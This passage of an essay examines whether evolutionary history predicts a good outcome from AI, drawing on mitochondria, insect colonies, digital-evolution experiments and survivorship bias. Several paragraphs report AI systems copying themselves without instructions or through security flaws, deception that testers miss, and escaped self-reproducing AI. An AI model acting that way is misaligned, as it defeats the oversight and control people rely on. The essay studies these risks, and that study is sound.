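Life continued after each of these upheavals, and in time it was usually at least as varied as before. But a large share of the species alive at the start of a mass extinction, in some cases most of them, died out. Recovery was also slow. Even one of the fastest known recoveries, that of mammals in western North America, took up to 300,000 years, about as long as our species has existed. After the end-Permian extinction, marine life took at least sixteen times as long just to regain its earlier number of species.

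## Comparative biology: what became of organisms that joined larger wholes

The second premise of the argument from evolutionary history is that much of the older life survived the great changes, either beside the new life or inside it. Fossils provide little evidence about life inside other life, because the bacteria that moved into larger cells left no shells. Biologists can instead compare the mitochondria in our cells with bacteria that still live on their own, or a worker ant with a solitary wasp, to see how joining a larger whole changed the organisms that joined.

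### The list of eight transitions

*Early evolution without a tree of life* sets out Maynard Smith and Szathmáry's list in order, from molecules that could copy themselves to human society. The table adds two things to this list: whether organisms or molecules that once reproduced separately became a new individual, and whether anything like the older form is alive today.

| Before | After | New individual? | Older form alive today? |
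|---|---|---|---|
| Self-copying molecules | Such molecules enclosed in compartments | Arguably | None known |
| Separate genes | Genes joined in chromosomes | Yes | None known outside cells |
| RNA as both gene and enzyme | DNA for genes, proteins for most other work | No | None known, though some viruses have RNA genes |
| Cells without a nucleus | Cells with a nucleus | Yes | Bacteria, and the similar-looking archaea |
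| Asexual populations | Sexual populations | Disputed | Many asexual organisms |
| Single-celled organisms | Animals, plants and fungi | Yes | Amoebae and many others |
| Solitary animals | Colonies with sterile workers | Yes | Most bees and wasps |
| Primate societies | Human societies with language | No | Apes and monkeys |

*A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* recounts critics' complaint that no single theory unified the eight. Language, for example, did not fuse early humans into a new organism, and people still have their own children. Biologists have therefore narrowed the idea to cases in which independent organisms became parts of a new individual. *Conflict and conflict resolution in the major transitions* defines such an individual as a stable, physically separate thing whose parts depend on one another, work together to reproduce and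 seldom conflict. The standard examples are the cell with a nucleus, the many-celled body and the insect colony. Farming, cities and the Industrial Revolution, which Agüera y Arcas adds to the list, do not fit the narrower definition because, like language, they did not turn people into parts of a new individual.

Maynard Smith and Szathmáry compiled their list of transitions to explain how complexity had built up in certain lineages, not to present each step as an improvement. Much of life took only a few of the steps. Most bacteria never went beyond DNA and proteins, and they have flourished for billions of years. *Viruses and mobile elements as drivers of evolutionary transitions* warns against taking "transition" to mean that complex organisms replace simple ones, since the two come to coexist.

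Other biologists have drawn up different lists. Nick Lane's ten great inventions of evolution include sight, warm blood and death, while Eugene Koonin counts the origin of viruses as a major transition. Biologists who list death or viruses are plainly not choosing entries for how good they are, so adding AI to such a list would not show whether AI will be good.

### Bacteria that became mitochondria

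More than 1.6 billion years ago, an archaeon and a bacterium began to live together, and the bacterium ended up inside the archaeon. *Autogenic transitions in individuality* (Rainey, 2026) stresses how unequal the result was. The archaeon gave rise to the nucleus, which holds most of the cell's genes and regulates the rest of the cell. The bacterium became the mitochondrion, which supplies energy.

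A human mitochondrion has 37 genes left, whereas its free-living relatives have well over a thousand. Some of the missing genes moved to the nucleus and others disappeared. Mitochondria still need more than a thousand kinds of protein, but their own genes encode only 13 of them, and the cell provides the rest. Rainey (2023), in the magazine *Max Planck Research*, calls mitochondria "in essence, subservient" to the cell.

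By number, mitochondria are among the most successful descendants any bacterium has had. Almost every animal, plant and fungus depends on them. Nobody has found a mitochondrion that can live without a cell, although one microbe from the gut of a chinchilla has lost all its mitochondria and survives without them.

Related bacteria that did not become mitochondria also did well. They are common in soil and sea, and one branch, which includes the typhus bacterium, lives inside animal cells. Its distant relatives helped make those cells possible by becoming mitochondria.

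If people were to AI what mitochondria are to the cell, there might be a great many of us, doing something useful. But the systems around us would hold most of what we needed to stay alive and would largely control whether we reproduced, and we couldn't be certain that they would always need us. Unlike mitochondria, as far as anyone can tell, we would also have feelings about our position.

### Cells that became body tissue

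A human body contains about 30 trillion cells, all descended from one fertilised egg. Only eggs and sperm can start a new generation, so every skin cell and liver cell belongs to a line that ends when the body dies. Most kinds of body cell keep a full set of genes but use only some of them. Red blood cells, the most numerous kind, lose their DNA as they mature.

This arrangement makes evolutionary sense because the cells of a body are nearly genetically identical. A gene that leads skin cells to work and die for the body can spread because the eggs and sperm carry copies of it. Biologists call transitions that join relatives "fraternal". They call those that join unrelated partners, such as the archaeon and the bacterium, "egalitarian", although the partners need not end up as equals.

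A cancer begins when a cell's descendants keep dividing after the body's signals should have stopped them. Nearly all cancers die with their host, but *Autogenic transitions in individuality* describes a few that have outlived theirs by spreading to other animals. Dogs pass one to each other, Tasmanian devils another, and clams and their relatives have several more. These tumour cells descend from an animal that may be long dead, and they evolve as a separate lineage. They have regained a kind of independence, but as parasites, and none has become free-living again.

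If humans became the equivalent of body tissue, we would work for a larger whole whose future did not include our descendants. Evolution could favor this sacrifice in cells because the cells of a body share their genes. People share only part of their genetic variation with strangers and no genes with AI, so the evolution of bodies gives no reason to think a similar sacrifice would suit us.

### Insects that became workers

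A honeybee colony has one queen and tens of thousands of workers, most of whom never have offspring. They can pass on their genes indirectly by raising the queen's young, their relatives. Workers can still lay unfertilised eggs, which would develop into males, but other workers eat most of them. Because the queen mates with many males, a worker is usually more closely related to the queen's sons than to other workers' sons. Workers therefore gain by stopping one another from breeding.

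Some ants have gone further. Fire-ant workers have no ovaries, so there is nothing to police.

Rainey considered whether the same could happen to humans. Unlike beehives, human societies do not produce offspring societies that resemble them, and even a government that forced groups to split and compete would have to keep enforcing the rules, because individuals would gain by breaking them. He thinks a human worker caste is an extremely remote possibility and that people now alive would find it "truly horrific". A colony with such a caste might still do very well, and a biologist who counted only colonies would record a success even though most of their members had no children.

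### How larger wholes suppress conflict

When parts can reproduce inside a whole, a part that copies itself faster may spread even if it harms the whole. If animals inherited mitochondria from both parents, for example, two populations would compete inside each cell, and the faster copiers could win even if they were worse at supplying energy. Most animals inherit mitochondria only from the mother. Rainey argues that inheritance from both parents would cause conflicts that harm the offspring and leave no way to stop damaging mitochondrial mutations from spreading.

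Selection among wholes can also stop a fast-growing part from displacing the others. In an experiment that Rainey reports, Dave Rogers and Ellen McConnell filled 60 small wells with equal mixtures of two strains of bacteria. The strains were the same except that one glowed green and the other red, and the green one grew faster. Every 48 hours, the experimenters chose 30 wells and took two samples of about 100 cells from each to start 60 new wells. When they chose wells at random, only green bacteria remained after 35 rounds. When they chose the wells closest to an equal mixture, both strains survived.

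This result gives some support to the hope that humans could merge safely with AI. Humans would be the slow-growing partner, and selection on the pair could protect them from being crowded out. But the red bacteria survived only because the experimenters selected for an equal mixture. If they had selected for mostly green wells, the same method would have removed most of the red bacteria. Selection on a whole protects a part only to the extent that the whole needs it to reproduce.

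Reversal is hard for a related reason. *A social path to human-like artificial intelligence* (2024) notes that the parts repeatedly become simpler. A mitochondrion gains nothing from a gene for finding food outside the cell, so a mutation that destroys the gene does no harm and can spread. After enough such losses, the part can no longer live on its own.

Early changes are easier to undo. Several lineages of sweat bees that once lived in small colonies have returned to solitary life, but no ants have. Even the few parasitic ants that have lost their workers still depend on colonies, because their queens move into other ants' nests and have the workers there raise their young. If people ever became parts of a larger individual, withdrawing would be easiest near the beginning, while AI still looked like a convenient tool.

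### Does everything persist?

Agüera y Arcas accepted the phrase "everything persists", and it is mostly true of broad kinds of life. Most of the older forms in the table are still alive, and many gained new places to live. For example, thousands of species of beetles and other small creatures live as guests in ants' nests.

The phrase is much less accurate for the organisms that joined. Their descendants lasted but lost the ability to live and reproduce alone. For humans to persist as free-living bacteria did, some would have to stay outside the merger, and the new wholes would have to leave room for them. Their survival would not show what happens to the people who join.

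Bacteria had the advantages, as outsiders, of being extremely numerous and reproducing quickly, and many lived on things that no animal could use. The other great apes have none of these advantages. They too belong to an older form that outlasted a transition, the one from primate societies to ours, but every species of them is now endangered, largely because people hunt them and clear their forests. Our closer relatives, such as the Neanderthals, are extinct. The apes seem a better guide than bacteria to what a more intelligent newcomer might do to those who remain outside, though they are only one case.

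Much depends on whether the newcomer uses the same resources as the organisms already there. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research warns that AI and people share resources, so a system that copies itself efficiently will "sooner or later" divert some that we need to survive. That is too strong as a general rule, because bacteria and animals have shared water, carbon and oxygen for hundreds of millions of years. But data centres use land and electricity that people also want, so AI could compete with us even though it does not eat our food.

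### Could people and AI become one individual?

The cases above would be most informative about AI if people and AI came to reproduce as a unit. Rainey and Michael Hochberg argued in *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?* (2025) that growing dependence between people and AI could lead natural selection to act on them together. In his 2026 paper, Rainey asks how this could happen when one partner invented the other. He calls such a transition "autogenic" because the new part arises inside the lineage that later absorbs it.

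Most things that lineages produce never become partners of this kind. A duplicated gene stays part of the same organism, and language depends on the people who speak it. Transmissible cancers show that a product can also break away from the organism it came from and harm it. In some microbial experiments, mutant cells that had exploited a simple group later started new groups. A rogue lineage can therefore become either harmful or an essential part, depending on the circumstances.

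Rainey describes three routes for AI. In the first, AI lasts without reproducing because developers retrain it and each version keeps what earlier ones gained. People would still be the only partner that evolved by natural selection, though their success might come to depend on the AI. He thinks present language models broadly fit this description, so by his own test no new individual has formed. In the second route, one could form if AI systems began to reproduce by themselves and then partnered with people, as the archaeon and the bacterium did with each other. In the third, one could form if children reliably inherited their parents' AI, an arrangement he imagined in 2023 and still regards as the clearest candidate.

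One objection is that people have always handed tools down to their children. Rainey accepts that humans and hammers have shaped each other, but a hammer cannot learn from its owner and respond at once, as an AI can. A more serious difficulty is that a human generation lasts about 25 years, so ten rounds of selection on families and their AI would take two and a half centuries. A government could impose rules of inheritance quickly, but their evolutionary effects would come slowly, while AI changes within months.

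Companies compete but do not ordinarily reproduce. Rainey suggests that this could change if an AI held a company's routines, knowledge and training methods, because the company's owners could then copy the AI to a new place and recruit staff around it. Competition would favour the companies that copied themselves most reliably, and they would tend to hire and keep people who complied with the AI's routines. This could happen faster than genetic evolution because nobody's genes would have to change.

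According to Rainey, the parts lost autonomy in every known transition of this kind. He sees nothing in evolutionary theory that guarantees control to the lineage that started the process, so humans could end up in the position of mitochondria. He writes that having invented AI "would confer no protection". Rainey is warning about what could happen if humans and AI formed a composite, and he calls his analysis speculative.

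Hochberg sounds calmer about a merger, which he describes in heise online's *Research* as "neither unusual nor necessarily threatening", since earlier losses of autonomy led to more complex and stable forms of organisation. But a colony can be stable and complex while its members live short or very narrow lives. A worker bee in summer, for example, lives for a few weeks. Shi (2026), in *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration*, adds that a human and an AI could evolve as a unit without forming a single mind. A person inside such a unit might still have interests of her own that go unmet.

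People have one advantage over the ancestors of mitochondria because they can discuss a merger beforehand. The German science news service idw reports that a merger would depend more on societies, governments and institutions than on the technology.

### Is AI evolving on its own?

In *Evolvable AI*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry worry about AI that evolves by itself, whether or not it merges with anybody. They distinguish a "breeder" scenario, in which people decide which systems count as successful and control their copying, from an "ecosystem" scenario, in which AI systems compete in an open environment and those that spread best become common even if nobody wants them. They argue that selfish copying in such an environment reliably produces cheating, parasitism and deception, even in very simple digital organisms.

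They also think AI could evolve faster than living things. Organisms usually have to wait for a useful random mutation, but an AI could pass on what it had learned, or find working code on the internet and add it to itself. Bacteria do something similar when they pick up genes for antibiotic resistance from other species.

The Brighter Side of News' *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution* summarises Müller, Steels and Szathmáry's case for a major transition. They argue that AI systems are becoming more complex, developers can combine and pass on parts of models in new ways, and teams of AI agents are beginning to work as larger units. But people still maintain the machines and limit how freely AI systems can evolve, and the three do not regard the transition as complete until both of those change.

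They also cite the rise of oxygen, a favourite example of the optimists, to show that an organism can cause a catastrophe unintentionally, just by spreading. But there is little evidence that oxygen killed most of the older microbes, so the example isn't much better evidence for this warning than it was for optimism.

In Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026), the evolutionary biologist Rob Brooks finds their analysis sound. But he doubts that AI is a major transition yet, because growing complexity and new kinds of cooperation also occur on a smaller scale in ordinary evolution. He thinks AI would qualify if it gave rise to a new realm of intelligent life, or if people and machines evolved together into a new kind of individual. Only the second would resemble the origin of mitochondria. Humans would not be part of a separate realm of intelligent life, so the history of great apes would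 be a closer comparison in that case.

Researchers have disputed whether AI is undergoing the relevant kind of selection since 2023, when Hendrycks argued that competition among companies already favours selfish systems. In their reply, *The Selfish Machine*, Boudry and Simon Friederich accept that AI meets the minimal definition of natural selection, since systems vary and developers copy some versions more than others. But they argue that evolution becomes less Darwinian as intelligent planners take more control of it, and the planners in this case want obedient, helpful products. Even fierce competition need not produce selfish machines if customers do not want to buy them.

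Human Progress' *Will Humanity Be Subjugated by Superintelligent AIs?* uses domestication as its model and defines a domesticated animal as one whose reproduction people control. By that standard, house cats are only partly domesticated, since most choose their own mates.

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry object that nobody is in charge of breeding AI. Anyone can copy and alter a model once its developer has published it, and users may select models for their ability to hold attention, evade filters or attack computers. Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, replies that thousands of people with no common plan also produced dog breeds and medieval crops. In his view, a criminal who selects an AI for its skill at attack is still a breeder, much as tobacco companies designed cigarettes to be addictive. He may be right to call this breeding, but cigarettes have killed a great many people,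 so control by human breeders doesn't guarantee a good result.

The two sides also disagree about whether greater intelligence makes AI harder to control, as breeding livestock for cunning might make the animals harder to control. Boudry points to chess computers, which have become far stronger than any grandmaster without becoming more rebellious. The example shows that skill at a task need not bring a wish to dominate. It is less informative about AI agents that write programs and use the internet, because a chess program can only choose moves.

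Boudry is also unimpressed by reports of deception. He argues that language models learn from human writing, so they will produce a deceitful character when one seems to fit the story, and that companies retrain models that misbehave. Müller and colleagues answer that deception gives a system power over people whether it comes from evolution or training. They add that breeders can judge a complex AI only by its behaviour, and may never see a rare but catastrophic failure in testing. Retraining can also address only the deception that testers notice, and if they miss much of it, they may end up favouring systems that are better at hiding it.

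It is harder to say how close AI is to evolving freely. In their July 2026 reply to Boudry, Müller and colleagues cited AI systems that had copied themselves without explicit instructions, and others that had made unauthorised copies by exploiting security flaws. They do not attribute this behaviour to evolution, but it removes one obstacle to an ecosystem scenario. They also argue that governments should prepare for the worst outcome that experts consider possible, which could include the collapse of society. That is a reason for precaution, but it does not make the worst outcome more likely. In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) call for a measurable standard that regulators could use to determine when an AI system has become evolvable enough to need special controls.

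Boudry expects that some AI systems will eventually reproduce without human control, either by accident or because someone releases them on purpose. He agrees they would be hard to eliminate, since the ones best at evading each imperfect attempt would survive it. But he predicts a long contest like the one between computer viruses and security software, and he notes that parasites rarely wipe out their hosts. He admits one exception to the general pattern, the large animals our ancestors drove to extinction, but argues that escaped AIs would also have to compete with tame AIs working for us.

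That defence requires the tame systems to be capable enough and reliably on our side. The comparison with parasites also has a limit. A parasite needs hosts, so a strain that kills them too quickly may die out with them. AI depends on people in a similar way for now, because we build the chips, supply the electricity and repair the machines. An AI that could do all of this itself would have no such reason to leave us alive.

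## Experiments and simulations: running evolution more than once

The third premise of the argument from evolutionary history is that the good outcomes were not luck, so similar upheavals would usually end well too. Earth's history cannot settle this, because it happened only once. Even the Big Five mass extinctions are not five independent trials, since each one after the first struck the descendants of the previous one's survivors.

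In 1989 the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould imagined rewinding the history of life and letting it run again. *Contrasting effects of historical contingency on phenotypic and genomic trajectories* quotes his prediction that any replay would follow "a pathway radically different from the road actually taken". Conway Morris (2010), in *Evolution*, argues that evolution is much more predictable than Gould thought. He points to the many cases in which separate lineages arrived at the same solution, such as the rotating motors that bacteria and archaea each evolved for swimming. Researchers can't replay Earth's history, so they run repeated trials with bacteria, computer programs and simulated planets.

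### Twelve populations of bacteria

In 1988 the biologist Richard Lenski started twelve populations of the gut bacterium *E. coli* from a single clone. Every day, his laboratory moves 1 per cent of each population into fresh liquid, where the cells double six or seven times before their sugar runs out. The laboratory also freezes a sample of each population every 500 generations, and researchers can revive these cells to restart a population from any of those points. The populations had passed 70,000 generations when *Genomic and phenotypic evolution of Escherichia coli* was published in 2020.

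*The Evolution of a Key Innovation in an Experimental Population* (Blount, 2011) lists many similarities among the twelve populations. All of them became better at growing in the laboratory's conditions, quickly at first and then more slowly. Their cells grew larger, and they all lost the ability to feed on ribose, a sugar the liquid does not contain. This is good evidence for Conway Morris's side, at least where natural selection can reach an improvement by small steps.

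The liquid contains about twelve times as much citrate as glucose, because the chemists who devised the recipe decades earlier had added citrate for other reasons. *E. coli* normally cannot take in citrate when oxygen is present, and microbiologists use this inability to help identify the species. After about 31,000 generations, some cells in just one of the populations began to feed on it. Their descendants soon dominated, and the population grew several times larger (Blount et al., 2012). The older kind of cell lived beside them for thousands of generations before it died out.

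This may have been a rare mutation that could have struck any population at any time, or it may have depended on earlier mutations that only this population had. Blount, Christina Borland and Lenski tested the two explanations in 2008 by restarting the population from frozen samples of different ages. *Historical contingency in the evolution of E. coli* (The Panda's Thumb, 2008) reports that no citrate users appeared among 8.4 trillion cells of the original ancestor, or among 9 trillion cells grown from 60 clones of the first 15,000 generations. Later clones were significantly more likely to produce them. The researchers concluded that some earlier mutation, present by generation 20,000, had made the new ability easier to evolve. Blount later found that the immediate cause of the ability was an accidental duplication of a stretch of DNA, which placed a dormant gene for importing citrate beside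 a genetic switch that is on when oxygen is present.

After thirty years, citrate use had evolved in only one of the twelve populations, and Leon, D'Alton and colleagues (2018) called the reason unclear in *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment*. A biologist who had seen only that population might well have concluded that *E. coli* will evolve to use citrate given enough time. Seeing the other eleven would have corrected her. We can't check conclusions about Earth's evolutionary history this way, because we have only one Earth to observe.

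Optimists can reasonably reply that an outcome that is rare in a thirty-year laboratory experiment may be nearly certain over thirty million years in an ocean. *Escherichia coli adaptation under prolonged resource exhaustion is characterized by extreme parallelism* (2024) points out that people use "contingency" to mean either an unlikely event or an event that depends on an earlier one but is quite likely once that has happened. Blount describes an example of the second kind from bryozoans, small sea animals that live in colonies. Two parts of their protective armour could evolve only after certain spines had appeared. These parts took 22 and 33 million years to follow, but then evolved several times independently.

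That answer works for traits that have evolved repeatedly, but as far as anyone knows, a species able to do science has evolved only once. We therefore cannot tell whether our kind of intelligence was as likely to evolve as the bryozoans' armour or much less likely. Evolving to use citrate was also only a partial success for the cells. According to a study listed on the website of Lenski's experiment, the LTEE, many citrate users die, and some populations that evolved on citrate alone seem to have become less fit.

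### Mass extinctions inside a computer

Lenski's experiment includes no catastrophes, unless the daily discarding of 99 per cent of the cells counts as one. Computer scientists can add catastrophes to their simulations, as Lehman and Miikkulainen did in *Extinction Events Can Accelerate Evolution* (2015). Their results are the best experimental support there is for the clearance form of the argument.

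Lehman and Miikkulainen's simpler model is a grid of 401 by 401 squares, each representing a niche, or way of life. A simulated organism has only two properties, the square it lives in and the probability that its offspring will move to a neighbouring one. Offspring inherit this probability with occasional small changes. They treat it as a measure of evolvability, by which they mean a lineage's capacity to produce new traits. Each square can support only a limited number of organisms. An extinction kills every organism except those in five occupied squares chosen at random.

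The model ran 50 times under each of five conditions, one without extinctions and four with extinctions at different intervals. Without extinctions, average evolvability rose until the grid was full, after about 2,000 generations, and then levelled off. With extinctions, it kept rising, and it rose most when extinctions were most frequent.

The reason is simple. Suppose a lineage occupies a share *q* of the inhabited squares. The chance that at least one of the five surviving squares belongs to it is roughly

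1 − (1 − q)^5

A lineage that holds a tenth of the squares has about a 41 per cent chance of surviving, while one that holds half has a 97 per cent chance. Repeated disasters favour lineages that spread quickly into new niches, because they hold more squares when disaster strikes.

Lehman and Miikkulainen then tested the idea on simulated robots, one on wheels in a maze and the other learning to walk on two legs. They evolved the robots' controllers 60 times under each condition. To measure evolvability, they made 200 mutated copies of a controller and counted how many different places the resulting robots reached. Populations that had gone through extinctions were again more evolvable. They often performed better too. The best walker from the runs with the most frequent extinctions went almost twice as far as the best from the runs without any.

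"Better" has a narrow meaning in most of these results, such as more evolvable. Influenza viruses are far more evolvable than elephants, but few people would call a world of influenza viruses an improvement. Lehman and Miikkulainen write that extinctions help evolution as a whole "to the *detriment* of specific lineages and species". Their model also guarantees a recovery, because five niches always survive, their inhabitants may always restock the grid, and conditions return to normal at once. They acknowledge that they exaggerated how severe and frequent extinctions are in nature. The benefit also built up over many extinctions, so the model gives less reason to expect much from a single one.

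How organisms die matters a great deal. In *Exploring Mass Extinction and Recovery in Communities of Digital Organisms*, Yedid (2007) used Avida, a system in which short computer programs copy themselves with occasional errors and compete for space and processing time. (Yedid, Charles Ofria and Lenski published a later version in 2009.) Programs get extra processing time by performing logical operations. The simplest operations use resources the experimenter supplies, and their by-products feed programs that can perform harder ones, so the community forms a food chain.

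Yedid let 100 communities of up to 3,600 programs evolve for 100,000 units of time, called updates. He then subjected them to one of two disasters. In a "pulse" extinction, he killed all but four programs at random. In a "press" extinction, he killed none directly but cut the supply of resources to a hundredth for 5,000 updates. The communities then had 100,000 updates to recover. The table gives the average time each level of the food chain took to regain its former activity.

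| Level of the food chain | Updates to recover from random killing | Updates to recover from famine |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 7,650 | 28,450 |
| Second | 6,900 | 32,200 |
| Third | 19,950 | 85,150 |
| Top | 37,050 | More than 100,000 |

Killing 99.9 per cent of the programs at random did less lasting damage than the famine. During the famine, complex abilities were more of a burden than a benefit, so programs that had lost them and copied themselves quickly took over. The average number of steps a program needed to copy itself fell from 1,356 to 282. When resources returned, these simpler programs had lost much of what they needed to rebuild the old abilities. Yedid also moved famine survivors into an empty world, where they still recovered more slowly than the survivors of random killing, so crowding was not the whole explanation.

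The communities recovered fully by one measure but not by another. After the famine, the number of kinds able to live together returned to about six, as before, but only 64 of the 100 communities could perform the hardest operation at the end, down from 87 beforehand. A count of species, which palaeontologists usually have to rely on, would not have shown this loss. Communities that Yedid left undisturbed continued to improve and finished with richer food chains, on average, than those that had suffered either disaster.

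These results do not contradict Lehman and Miikkulainen's. Their extinctions killed at random and favored lineages that could spread into many niches, whereas Yedid's famine favored simplicity. Real catastrophes have some of both. The asteroid was closer to a pulse, while the long heat and lack of oxygen at the end of the Permian were closer to a press. Survival in an AI transition would hardly be random. If the transition were drawn out, people and institutions would adapt to it, and those adaptations could hinder recovery afterward, as they did in Yedid's experiment.

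Experimenters control a famine a little less than they control a cull. As *A Comparison of the Effects of Random and Selective Mass Extinctions* explains, they don't choose which programs die in a famine, because that depends on how the community responds. But they still decide when the famine ends, and they always restore the old supply in full.

In *Evolution takes multiple paths to evolvability when facing environmental change* (2024), Kumawat, Lalejini and colleagues found two ways in which digital organisms evolved to adapt faster. Some evolved genomes whose mutations tended to suit environments their ancestors had already met. Higher mutation rates helped in entirely new environments, although in living things they also produce more harmful mutations. A long history of upheavals may therefore prepare life better for similar upheavals than for new kinds.

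### Planets that might have failed

The digital experiments always leave survivors to repopulate the world, so they leave out the worst outcome, the extinction of all life. Tyrrell (2020), in *Chance played a role in determining whether Earth stayed habitable*, simulated planets that could become uninhabitable. He wanted to explain how Earth had stayed habitable for more than 3 billion years while the Sun grew about 30 per cent brighter. A lasting imbalance of 25 per cent between the carbon entering and leaving the air, oceans and soils could also have ended life on Earth by freezing the seas within a few million years.

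Most scientists credit some natural thermostat. A few think that Earth may simply have been lucky, since among billions of planets some would stay habitable by chance, and only those could have inhabitants wondering about it. Tyrrell built a model in which both explanations could be partly right. A single equation governs a planet's temperature *T*:

dT/dt = f(T) + φt

f(T) is the rate at which the planet's own feedbacks warm or cool it at a given temperature. φt is a slow push on temperature that grows with time, such as that from a brightening star. A planet is stable if f(T) warms it when it is cold and cools it when it is hot. Tyrrell chose each planet's feedbacks at random, with no bias towards stability. He then applied random shocks representing events such as eruptions and asteroid impacts. A typical planet that lasted the whole run received about 12,000 shocks of around 2 °C, 220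 of around 8 °C, and two or three of around 32 °C. A run failed as soon as the temperature left the range from −10 to 60 °C.

Tyrrell simulated 100,000 planets and ran each one 100 times, with the same feedbacks but a new starting temperature and new shocks each time. The planet stayed habitable for 3 billion years in only about 1.5 per cent of the ten million runs. In all, 8,710 planets stayed habitable at least once, and just one did so every time. About 4,500 of the 8,710 did so in fewer than ten of their hundred runs, according to his university (University of Southampton, 2020).

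A planet that stayed habitable in its first run had, on average, a 39 per cent chance of doing so in a second. This is about 27 times the average for all planets, so a success is good evidence that a planet has helpful feedbacks. But such a planet would still be more likely to fail than succeed if run again. Commenting on the work in Eos, the scientist Waltham compared habitability to show business, which takes both talent and luck.

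We should not read 39 per cent as Earth's own odds, because Tyrrell's model represents only a planet's temperature, and the feedbacks in it are guesses. When he tried 37 variations on his assumptions, success rates changed greatly, although luck and feedbacks both mattered in every one. The model does show that billions of years of success are compatible with poor prospects at the start.

Tyrrell mentions ice ages in Earth's history so extreme that they may have nearly ended all life, and says that the arrival of oxygen-producing photosynthesis set off extreme glaciation. If he is right, one of the upheavals that optimists like to cite may have come close to wiping out life on Earth.

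### Do most biospheres die young?

Tyrrell's planets have no evolving life. In *The Case for a Gaian Bottleneck*, Chopra and Lineweaver (2016) suggest that life has to take control of its planet's climate early, and that it usually fails. "Gaian" refers to the Gaia hypothesis, James Lovelock's idea that life helps keep its planet habitable.

They argue that life may often get started, because rocky planets, water and simple organic chemicals seem to be plentiful. But a young planet's climate is unstable. Warmth puts more water vapour into the air, which traps more heat, while ice reflects sunlight, which makes a cold planet colder. Venus lost nearly all its water, and most of what Mars kept is frozen.

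On Earth today, the weathering of rock probably helps keep the climate stable. Warming speeds up weathering, which removes carbon dioxide from the air and cools the planet. This works best with plenty of dry land, but Chopra and Lineweaver cite an estimate that land covered only 2 to 3 per cent of Earth's surface even 2.5 billion years ago. They therefore doubt that weathering could have stabilised the climate during the first billion years. Unless microbes evolved quickly enough to regulate the greenhouse gases, their planet would have frozen or lost its water. Chopra and Lineweaver think that microbes usually evolve too slowly, and that most life in the universe has died out within about a billion years.

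This is a hypothesis, and Chopra and Lineweaver did not simulate any planets to test it. They say that living organisms on Mars or Venus with an origin separate from ours would count against it. Fossils of extinct microbes there would fit it well. Cowing (2025), in *Other Earths, Gaian bottlenecks and Darwinized Gaias*, reports a recent restatement of the idea, which starts from the tens of billions of wet, rocky planets thought to orbit at a suitable distance from stars in our galaxy. Astronomers have yet to confirm life, past or present, on any of them.

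Other researchers think that life normally stabilises its planet, but they have always struggled to explain how. Natural selection improves organisms because they compete and reproduce, and planets do not have offspring. Richard Dawkins objected in 1982 that for planets to have evolved good regulation, the universe would have to be full of dead planets whose regulation had failed. (Chopra and Lineweaver accept this and list it among their predictions.) Free and Barton, whose work they discuss, replied that no selection among planets is necessary. Organisms affect the climate through the by-products of traits that evolved for other reasons, and on a planet with a good start these effects will probably prolong life more often than they shorten it.

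*A Gaian Habitable Zone* (2023) supports that reply with simulations of many planets whose species affect the temperature. Any one planet may suddenly jump from one stable state to another, but on average life maintained or even improved its own conditions. The paper attributes this to "sequential selection with memory". Communities that disturb their own climate tend to break down, while those that steady it tend to last, and each new community inherits something from the one before. A weaker version of the idea, in which failed planets merely dropped out of the count, would prove little, because the remaining planets would look better and better even if none had improved.

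Theorists are still working on the mechanism. Boyle and six co-authors (2025) used a mathematical model to show how different versions of a natural chemical cycle could compete through their effects on climate, and how geochemical feedbacks might then make the winning version's effect irreversible. In *Does Gaia Need to Be Darwinized?*, Arthur and Wilkinson (2026) agree that the theory of Gaia needs a sound evolutionary basis but find that the best-known attempt to supply one, by the biologist W. Ford Doolittle, lacks critical pieces. Tyrrell, by contrast, considers the Gaia hypothesis inconsistent with recent evidence.

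If life does tend to stabilize conditions on its planet, Earth's long habitability owes less to luck than Tyrrell's model implies. That would give the optimists only limited support, because a planet can remain habitable on average even when a jump from one climate to another kills most of its species.

### Is one successful run typical?

A history like ours would be typical only if life were likely to survive its upheavals, recover from them, and then produce something like us. The chance of all three is the chance that life survives, times the chance that it recovers if it survives, times the chance that it produces something like us if it recovers. Even if each of these chances were one half, only one world in eight would do all three.

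The evidence is most encouraging about recovery. Digital communities regained most of what they had lost after random killing, and the number of coexisting kinds recovered even after famine. Survival is much less certain, because the planetary models' results depend on assumptions nobody can yet check. As for whether a species like ours would evolve again, the bacterial experiments suggest that evolution repeats easy improvements reliably but difficult ones rarely, at least over the periods observed so far.

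None of these experiments measures how typical Earth's history was, but together they make it unsafe to assume that it was typical. They also show that a good outcome on average may not be good for those who live through the change. In Lehman and Miikkulainen's simulations, later populations were more evolvable partly because extinctions had repeatedly emptied nearly every niche.

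## Probability theory: what survivors can learn from having survived

The fourth premise of the argument from evolutionary history is that the upheavals people can study are a fair sample of upheavals in general. One reason to doubt this is that nobody can study an upheaval that wiped out their own ancestors, so our history might look fortunate however dangerous such events usually are.

An everyday case makes the doubt easier to assess. In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, Thomas (2024) imagines David, who wants to know whether a Mediterranean diet is good for the heart. David seeks out ten people who eat this way and have reached 100, and he finds that none of them has had a fatal heart attack. Anyone who had would not have reached 100, so he could probably have found ten such people even if the diet were quite unhealthy.

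David's mistake is survivorship bias, which means drawing conclusions from a sample that leaves out the cases that did not last. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) credits the first description of it to the statistician Abraham Wald, who studied battle damage to aircraft in the Second World War. The bullet holes in returning planes showed where a plane could be hit and keep flying, because planes hit in worse places had crashed. Investors make the same mistake when they judge fund managers only by the funds that are still open.

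Thomas, a philosopher at Oxford, then supposes that David had instead picked his ten people at random when they were young, and that all ten had reached 100. In that case, their long lives would be good evidence for the diet. The people and their hearts could be the same in both stories, but in the first, David chose people because they had survived.

It is hard to say which story is more like ours. Nobody picked Earth for us because it had survived, but we couldn't be here to study it if it hadn't. The second fact is an example of an observation selection effect, a limit on what observers can see that comes from the conditions they need to exist. Philosophers and astronomers have argued for about twenty years over whether this effect should change our estimates of past danger.

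### Why survivors find a quieter past

Some astronomers think Earth must be very unusual, because its catastrophes were severe enough to make room for new kinds of life but never severe enough to end all life. Ćirković (2007) replied in *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* that we can't infer this from Earth's past alone, because anyone able to raise the question must have a past that allowed them to exist.

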